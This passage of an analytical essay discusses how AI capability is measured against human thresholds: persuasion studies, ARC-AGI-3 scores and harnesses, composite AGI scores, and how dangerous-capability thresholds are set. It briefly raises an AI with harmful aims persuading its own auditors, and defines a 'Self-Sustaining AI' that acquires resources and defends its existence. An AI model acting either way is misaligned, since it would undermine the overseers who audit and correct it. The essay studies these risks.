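Fraud and emotional dependence can ruin lives, but on present evidence they are harms to individuals. Even if AI had caused all $21 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, that would not amount to mass death, wrecked infrastructure or a lasting loss of human control. Fraud could still be a step towards serious harm. Someone who tricks a power company's engineer into revealing a password may do far more damage than someone who steals the engineer's savings. The damage depends on what the password gives access to and on the attacker's technical skill, neither of which has much to do with conversation.

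Mass persuasion is harder to judge. If a campaign had one conversation with one in 20 voters and shifted each one's opinion by a lasting 1.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.1 points. That could decide a very close vote, but it is far from control of a country. The experiments don't show what would happen if people talked to the same persuasive system every day for years, or if a few companies decided what most such systems would argue for. Dennett's fear of a general collapse in trust is also untested, since no experiment on individuals could measure such a collapse.

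Persuasion creates serious risk most directly when an AI uses it on the people who oversee it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims could use persuasion to influence its auditors. Auditors would know they were dealing with a machine, so the system would gain nothing by passing as human. Results from paid volunteers discussing British policy may not apply to trained auditors with access to a system's records. If they do, auditors would be safer if they suspected that the system was trying to persuade them, and safer still if they didn't have to rely on what it told them.

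## Can AI adapt to unfamiliar situations as people do?

GPT-4.5 reliably passed for a person only when it had been told what kind of person to be. People usually have to work out for themselves how to behave in a new setting. A new employee soon learns, without being told, whom to ask for help and which rules everyone ignores. Adaptation is hard to test in a machine because material new to a model this year may be in its training data next year.

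### Skill and the ability to gain it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by training a system on enough data. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat someone who has played a thousand, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula takes how far a system must go beyond what it knows to master a task, divides this by its prior knowledge plus its experience, and averages the result over many tasks.

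On this view, a fixed set of questions can't measure intelligence, because it shows how skilled a system is but not how much training the skill took. Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, was designed to make training less useful. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and the official questions are secret, so a system can't memorise the answers.

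The puzzles remained difficult for AI for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. But the paper also explains how developers can prepare a model for the secret puzzles without seeing them. They can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, so that the secret puzzles are variations on ones it has already practiced.

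The foundation thinks this has happened, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, though it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

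ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The original instructions told a model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and how to reply.

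A player might press a key, see a block move and conclude that they control the block. After some exploration, they might notice that touching one shape rotates another, and guess that the two have to match. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players need only basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

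To set a human standard, the foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some ordinary people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so it is more demanding than an average of everyone who tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

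### What extra moves cost

If people need *h* actions to complete a level and an AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40. Then *h*/*a* is 0.5, and the AI scores 0.5², or 25%, for completing the level. Without squaring, it would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous to systems that try everything until something works. The 1.15 cap limits the reward for beating the human baseline, in case an AI finds an unusual shortcut.

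Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. One that matches people on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

Mid-range scores are therefore ambiguous. An AI could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by playing some games perfectly and failing at others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the second explanation is usually closer to the truth. Once a leading model has worked out a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

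Only actions in the game count toward efficiency, and a model can think without limit between them, so it can be efficient in moves while wasting a lot of computing. Astra's best run on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### From under 1% to 100%

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own context management |
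|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the figure for Opus 4.6, which was the best at release. A system that matched people on the easy first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%, so Opus 4.6 made very little progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the 30.16%, which may be slightly low because there was time to test the model at only one reasoning effort setting.

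The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. ARC Prize rewrote its standard prompt to invite models to carry useful context forward, and it didn't retest six earlier models because of the cost, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt might have helped Opus 4.6 a little but is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, followed in November by 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6 is close to Astra's 99.9% and far from 62.7%, so the later tests probably also used the providers' own context management.

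Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This supports Chollet's complaint about fixed question sets, since a model that does very well on the old puzzles can still fail almost completely at a new kind of game.

In the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and the order of moves to make. In another setup that let it write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, then added code for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened.

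People may learn these games quite differently from AI models. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud through 144 successful games so that researchers could compare how people and models explore. A difference in method would bear on whether AI thinks as people do, but it matters less for risk.

Chollet's own definition gives a better reason to be cautious about the near-perfect scores. It measures learning against all of a system's experience, including its training, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only experience within the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen such a game, if both made the same moves. The foundation designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such practice. But by November developers had had eight months to study the public games,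 and the scores alone can't show how much they trained for the test.

### Which harness measures the model?

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same hidden games, run with two different harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses a long history into a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

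ARC Prize originally wanted no special software, or harness, on its official leaderboard because people can build their own insight into a harness, and the score then partly measures their insight. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this with the example of a Duke University harness designed around three public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three, so the example shows that the harness helped on one unfamiliar game and not the other, but not that it worked only on games its builders knew.

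In July, OpenAI objected to the standard harness because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a record of moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on games that are easier than the hidden ones. Still, its explanation that forgetting lowered the score is convincing, since a person who forgot their own thoughts after every move would also play badly.

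Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he thinks harnesses built for the benchmark should not be allowed, but general settings available to every customer should be. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses.

Astra's scores depend heavily on memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none", twice its 17.5% at "low". This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

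TNW also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which appeared in its own coverage too, because the two figures come from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a large gain.

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems better for comparing AI with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. It is also the better guide to risk, because anyone who uses Astra can use the same settings. ARC Prize still reasonably argues that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, since deciding what will be worth remembering is part of adapting, and Astra seems weak at it. But general-purpose software can compensate for that weakness, just as a persona prompt compensated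 for GPT-4.5's.

### Trouble adapting or trouble seeing?

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture, but a model receives each frame as text and has to work out from 4,096 cell values that some of them form a key-shaped object next to a wall. Low scores might therefore reflect trouble reading the grid. The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) favours this explanation, with the claim that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

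*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the idea with versions of five public games that used short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in March, cleared every level of all five. People also showed no advantage in efficiency. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, but it is hard to explain such a large improvement by difficulty alone.

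*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the obstacle, because with the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 nearly mastered a game through the same interface. But the harness also let the model run programs on past frames, which may have made up for trouble reading them.

If perception was a large part of the problem, models in March could already adapt better than their scores suggested, and part of the later rise came from reading the grids better. September 2026 would then be the latest plausible date for AI matching ordinary people at this kind of adaptation, and it may have happened earlier.

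### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation within a session, not continual learning. A human attempt at one of its games typically took seven or eight minutes, and nobody could try the same game twice. In the standard harness, a model's notes last for only one game.

A model normally loses what it has learned about a game when the session ends, unless the harness has saved it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in a 2025 attempt to define AGI ability by ability. Saved files can partly make up for this. For example, a model could reuse Astra's maze solver in a later session if it found the file and recognised when the solver applied.

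ARC-AGI-3 suggests a way to measure this. For each game, the foundation estimates how few actions a player would need if they already understood the rules. The extra actions a player takes on a first attempt show how much exploration they needed. A tester could let people and AI systems play a game, give them other work for a week, then bring them back to new levels with the same rules. If a player needed 400 actions the first time and 100 on comparable levels a week later, lasting learning would have reduced the number of actions by 75%. Testing a fresh copy of the AI on the new levels, without the saved files, would show how much of that reduction came from memory and how much from the new levels being easier.

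The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure the gap between AI and people over days or weeks, and that gap shouldn't be inferred from them. It could be wider than the scores suggest, because an AI that performs very well for an afternoon might retain nothing the next day. But it could also be narrower, since an AI with well-organized notes might remember more than a person would.

This distinction affects risk in two ways. A network intrusion that takes only a few hours doesn't require continual learning, but a campaign lasting months probably does, because the intruder has to build on what earlier attempts revealed. Continual learning would also weaken safety testing, because a system that keeps learning after its release may change in ways the tests didn't capture. Copying makes this problem more serious, because what one copy learns could spread to thousands of others within a day.

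### Learning to imitate a stranger

Chollet's objection to fixed questions doesn't apply to a test in which the questioner invents the questions. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Turing's game in which any agent can try to imitate any other, where an agent is anything that exchanges messages in turns.

Suppose system A has to imitate system B. A copy of B acts as judge and talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or A imitating B. The judge must decide which it is, and would be right half the time by guessing. A passes if the judge is right no more than ½ + *ε* of the time, where *ε* is a small margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 5 percentage points, A passes if the judge is right at most 55% of the time.

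The researchers ran the game among nine language models. In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro pretended to be Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude judge accused it of performing "Claude-ness", Gemini admitted to being theatrical, and the judge decided that only a real Claude would be so reflective. Model A may fool model B, and B may fool model C, even though A fails to fool C, so the researchers gave each model an overall rating, much as chess federations rate players. The ratings ranked the models in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks, although the game has no fixed questions. The judges relied on style, but they also asked about science and logic more often than human judges do in ordinary Turing tests.

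Another version comes closer to testing adaptation because it lets the imitator question a copy of its target before the game starts, so it can learn to imitate something it had never met before. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that this can determine whether the imitator succeeds. In their example, the target always asks for a secret password, so an imitator is caught at once unless it has learned the password by questioning the copy.

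In the experiments, however, results with this questioning phase were broadly similar to results without it. That may be because the researchers chose models that had been available for some time and had probably seen one another's writing in training, so they had little left to discover. The imitators, targets and judges were all language models, so the ratings compare models only with one another, not with people. The method would test adaptation better if the target were new and behaved in ways nobody had written about.

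### What a convincing test would need

A test of adaptation most obviously needs new material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a sensible check, under which two games are too similar if one program that solves both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. Testers would have to keep producing games that pass such a check, because each published set soon becomes practice material. Novelty matters for risk because a dangerous system would often have to get past precautions it had never encountered.

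The test should also take place in a world that reacts. In ARC-AGI-3, the same move always has the same effect, nothing happens until the player acts, and the player can restart a level. During a real break-in, an alarm can go off while the intruder is still thinking, and a security team that spots the intruder will change the passwords. A system that is superb at working out fixed rules might still be poor at dealing with opponents who change them. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

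Mistakes should also carry a penalty, so the emphasis on action efficiency is useful. Suppose each move inside a network carries a 1% chance of detection. An intruder who needs 100 moves has about a 37% chance of staying hidden, and one who needs 48 has about a 62% chance. Halving the number of moves, as Astra did compared with the human baseline, can therefore matter in an attack, even if both intruders would succeed with unlimited time.

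A fair comparison would give people and AI systems similar memory and tools, and report the full range of human results, including those of people who gave up. It would also include experts. ARC Prize's testers came from the general public, which suits claims about how ordinary people adapt but not claims about harms that require specialist skill.

Finally, researchers need to check whether the scores predict performance outside the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as making the same demands on agents as real-world tasks, including novelty, ambiguity and planning. This is plausible but needs evidence. One test would be whether models that do well at the games also do well in a simulated factory with control software they have never seen. So far, low scores have been a poor guide to what models can't do. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol was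 scoring 7.8%, OpenAI said the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

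## Can one score show that AI reasons and thinks at human level?

AI's reasoning has improved most visibly in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of hard problems whose top level, Tier 4, is research-level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

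Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. Even if all of those problems had been impossible before the fixes, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%.

On hard mathematics with known answers, AI now seems to reason at least as well as most experts. But a FrontierMath problem contains everything needed to solve it, and it has one answer, which its author knows and a computer can check. A doctor with a puzzling patient has to decide what to ask, which answers to believe and when to stop ordering tests. Success at mathematics is weak evidence that an AI can reason in that way, and even weaker evidence that it can remember the patient a week later.

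Some critics also question what AI's mathematical results show about intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discuss AI proofs of open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They think the AI mostly searched quickly through existing techniques and recombined them, and they note that some of the problems were still open only because few people had tried them. The second point doesn't apply to Tier 4, which Epoch designed to be hard. The first might apply, but it matters less for risk, because a new attack on a computer network can also be a recombination of old techniques.

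### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the rest of human thinking along with mathematics. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They based their list of the required abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many modern IQ tests follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and seeing which results rose and fell together. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on another, both tests probably draw on the same ability.

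The AGI Score gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
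| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. A storage task might ask the model for a grocery list the user mentioned in an earlier conversation. One retrieval task asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a model should reply that he never fought one. Both models earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the AGI Score, though it came out only a month after the best model had scored about 5% on Tier 4. The two results are compatible because the AGI Score tests the arithmetic, geometry and calculus that a well-educated adult might know. Astra couldn't score higher than GPT-5 on the mathematics section, however much better it is at mathematics.

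Adaptation counts for only one point in 100. The paper tests it with a card-sorting game in which the player works out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no points for this, and it also missed two points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples. Full marks for all on-the-spot reasoning would have raised its total only from 57 to 60. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous when it can adapt like a person would therefore learn almost nothing from a change in the total.

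Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks that the score covers and let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. That makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders may disagree. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so no 2026 model had an official score there.

It is also unclear how an ordinary person would score. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every area tested, and plenty of university graduates would fall short of that. The choice of abilities is also based on patterns in human test results, and AI abilities may group together quite differently. People who are good at mathematics tend to have decent memories, but GPT-5 scored ten for mathematics and zero for memory storage.

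### What should one zero do to the total?

Adding up the scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and so be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

A geometric mean penalizes weaknesses more than an ordinary average does, but it is a poor guide to progress because a single point can change it so much. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so one zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is 0% solely because it scored zero on memory storage. One point for storage would have raised its ordinary average to 58% and its geometric mean to 49%.

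Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something in between. He argues that a system's weakest part often limits the whole, so general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. His measure uses a family of averages:

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 low scores pull the result down even further. Fourati averages the results over values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

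He starts from an older GPT-5 total of 58%, but his handling of zeros is a larger problem. To keep the formula from returning zero, he replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score. His table therefore gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, when the true value is zero. The size of the replacement is arbitrary but greatly affects the result, as a recalculation from the published total of 57% shows.

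| Number used in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean | Fourati's combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a full score | 15% | about 23% |
| One thousandth of a full score | 31% | about 28% |

The combined measure is much steadier than the geometric mean, but a single zero still lowers it a lot. The imaginary system with perfect scores in nine areas and no memory storage would get about 38%.

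Fourati thinks even 24% is too high, because each of the ten scores is a total that can hide zeros. When he combines the parts of on-the-spot reasoning with a geometric mean, GPT-5's score drops from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. But anyone who divides abilities finely enough will find more zeros. A brilliant physicist who can't tell which of two musical notes is higher would also score very low on a measure like this.

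Fourati supports his figures by comparing them with results from other tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that a version of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence because the two comparisons use different tests, and percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen a lot since then, even for small models.

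Whether to add or multiply the scores depends on the task. Multiplying makes sense for a plan that needs every ability, but a lack of long-term memory may hardly matter for a break-in that takes one afternoon. No single average suits both tasks, which is a good reason to follow Hendrycks and colleagues' advice and look at the ten scores separately.

### Comparing AI with a sample of people

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with people. They say existing measures lack robust human comparisons and don't cover the full breadth of human thinking. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Two more, problem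 solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

This list fits the idea of a human-like threshold better than the AGI Score does. The list includes learning as a separate item, and Burnell and colleagues say that robust adaptation requires a system to keep what it learns over time. It also includes social cognition, which covers much of what people need for conversation.

To test a system, researchers would give it a range of tasks for each faculty, with private questions and an outside auditor. They would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning, for example, but only 20% at learning.

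Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in 11. Most people, then, would fall below the median on at least one faculty. The researchers think a system that did so would probably struggle in at least some real situations, but that also seems true of most people.

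Tools complicate the comparison. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But a test without tools may not represent the system people will use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they think researchers will have to settle some of these questions test by test.

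So far this is mostly a plan. The paper profiles only three imaginary systems, and the researchers acknowledge that there are few good tests of several faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results to be announced on 1 June 2026. No profile of a real AI system is known to have come out of the contest yet.

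### The case that human-level AI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), concludes that the evidence is already good enough to say it does. Three of them are researchers at UC San Diego and one is a philosopher at the University of Virginia. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

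Chen and colleagues group their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we demand of people.

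They also answer common objections. One is that intelligence needs a body, and they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Another is that AI needs far more examples than a child does, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took one year. That is a good answer if intelligence means skill. But Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, which would make the slower player less intelligent.

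The tiers, as Johnson summarizes them, don't require a system to retain what it learns from one day to the next. This helps explain why one group of researchers gave GPT-5 a score of 57% in October 2025 and another declared that AI had reached human-level intelligence four months later. The leading models had improved in the meantime, but the two groups were also measuring different things.

Some of the published replies criticize that choice. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the Comment switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story similarly objects that the Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses movement as a requirement because that would be biased towards humans.

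Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in Nature, argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable ability in new situations, and that success on tests is poor evidence of this. Developers can train models for the tests. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, without being able to reason about people.

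Their best example compares how humans and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a serious weakness in the models, but it appears in their behaviour, so a better test could measure it. The example supports broader tests more than it supports giving up on behaviour as evidence.

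*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in Nature, calls the comparison itself unfair. Vannacci argues that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that language models work by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, through statistical optimisation. In his view, this explains what they do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related argument at Daily Nous. He says a quick look is enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

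Maudlin is right that how a system was made affects what we should infer from its behaviour. Vannacci's argument seems weaker. We can't tell whether a model can find a flaw in software just from knowing that it predicts tokens, as we can't tell who can play the violin just from knowing that brains run on electrical and chemical signals. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

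Most of this dispute, like the one over Block's lookup table, has little bearing on danger, which depends on what a system can do. Reliability is an exception, because a system that is confidently wrong at an important step may ruin its own attack or wreck a power station it controls.

### Would a higher score mean more danger?

AI abilities tend to improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that various AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used for a model's initial training. A model with a much higher general score than its predecessor will therefore probably also be better at hacking and biology.

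But a correlation like this can arise simply because developers improve everything over time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't help identify the most articulate child among ten-year-olds. Likewise, a general score may distinguish a 2026 model from a 2023 model without showing which of two 2026 models is better at hacking.

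Even a strong correlation can hide a sudden jump. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a general test, and 5, 10, 15 and 60 on a cyberattack test. The correlation is 0.87, but someone extrapolating from the first three models would have expected the fourth to score 20 on the cyberattack test, a third of its actual score.

Two official AGI Scores are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation with dangerous capability yet, but the score's contents suggest it would be a poor predictor. One of its science questions, for example, is which molecule is the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration. GPT-4 already had full marks for science in 2023, so a later model could become an expert virologist without gaining a point. Programming isn't on the list of abilities, so a model could also become a far better hacker while its score stayed the same.

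The score could also rise a lot without much added danger. Vision, hearing and speed account for 17 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing. A model that improved only in those areas would score 74 and follow films much better, but it wouldn't necessarily have any more knowledge of how to break into a bank. A ten-point gain in memory storage would be more worrying, because lasting memory would help with campaigns that take months.

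Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a measure of danger, and they say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that research still needs to show how each of their ten faculties relates to performance in the real world. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* reports that a group of researchers writing in *Science* rejects the idea of a single scale leading up to human level. They would instead ask whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Sotala's crucial capabilities suggest that the same question can be asked about harm.

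### Milestones that don't depend on AGI

*A Definition of AGI* separately defines several kinds of AI that matter for strategy and says some could arrive before or after AGI.

- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure such as energy grids.
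- **Self-Sustaining AI** can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can do all the work of AI research and development without human input, and produce markedly more advanced systems.

The definitions published with the AGI Score give little support to the view that AI can't be a serious risk until it matches humans. A Pandemic AI could have no lasting memory and a very poor ear for music. Self-Sustaining AI seems closest to the human-like threshold, because surviving indefinitely would involve many unfamiliar situations, but even it wouldn't need to be good at casual conversation.

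The paper doesn't score any model against these definitions, and they set a high bar. A Pandemic AI must "engineer and produce" a pathogen, so a model that talked an amateur through the lab work might not qualify, even though it could help kill a great many people. A Cyberwarfare AI must carry out its campaign as well as design it, but a hostile government might need help with only the hardest step. Waiting for AI to meet these definitions would therefore mean ignoring systems that become dangerous earlier because a person supplies what they lack.

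## How are thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities set?

Acting before a Pandemic AI exists requires a lower threshold, set at the point where AI could supply whatever a dangerous person lacks. Analysts usually start by describing how a harm would happen, then identify the step where AI's help would be decisive and the capability a model would need to provide it. They then choose tests that could show that a model lacks this capability, and decide in advance which safeguards will follow if the tests don't show this.

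### From an attacker to a safeguard

Analysts setting a threshold for a dangerous capability first have to decide who the attacker is, because the same advice can help some attackers more than others. For example, someone with a science degree and no experience of weapons who wants to kill many people with a known biological agent would have to plan the attack, obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, all without getting caught. Advice that greatly improved that person's chances might make no difference to a government weapons programme, which already employs experts.

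A chatbot can give advice, but it can't supply a motive or materials. An expert knows what to do when a procedure goes wrong, while an amateur with nobody to ask may get stuck. If that is what stops most amateurs, a patient and knowledgeable AI could remove the obstacle. If they mostly fail because they lack materials or practical skill, a threshold based on advice is set for the wrong capability.

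Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree.

Testers can't let an amateur make a real weapon, so they test for abilities a model would need to be a useful adviser. A model that can't answer ordinary questions about biology can't guide anyone through laboratory work. Failing an easy test is therefore good evidence that the dangerous capability is absent, if testers tried thoroughly to elicit it. Passing is much weaker evidence that the capability is present, because a model can answer textbook questions and still be no help when an experiment fails. As models improve and pass the easy tests, testers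 need harder ones to rule the capability out.

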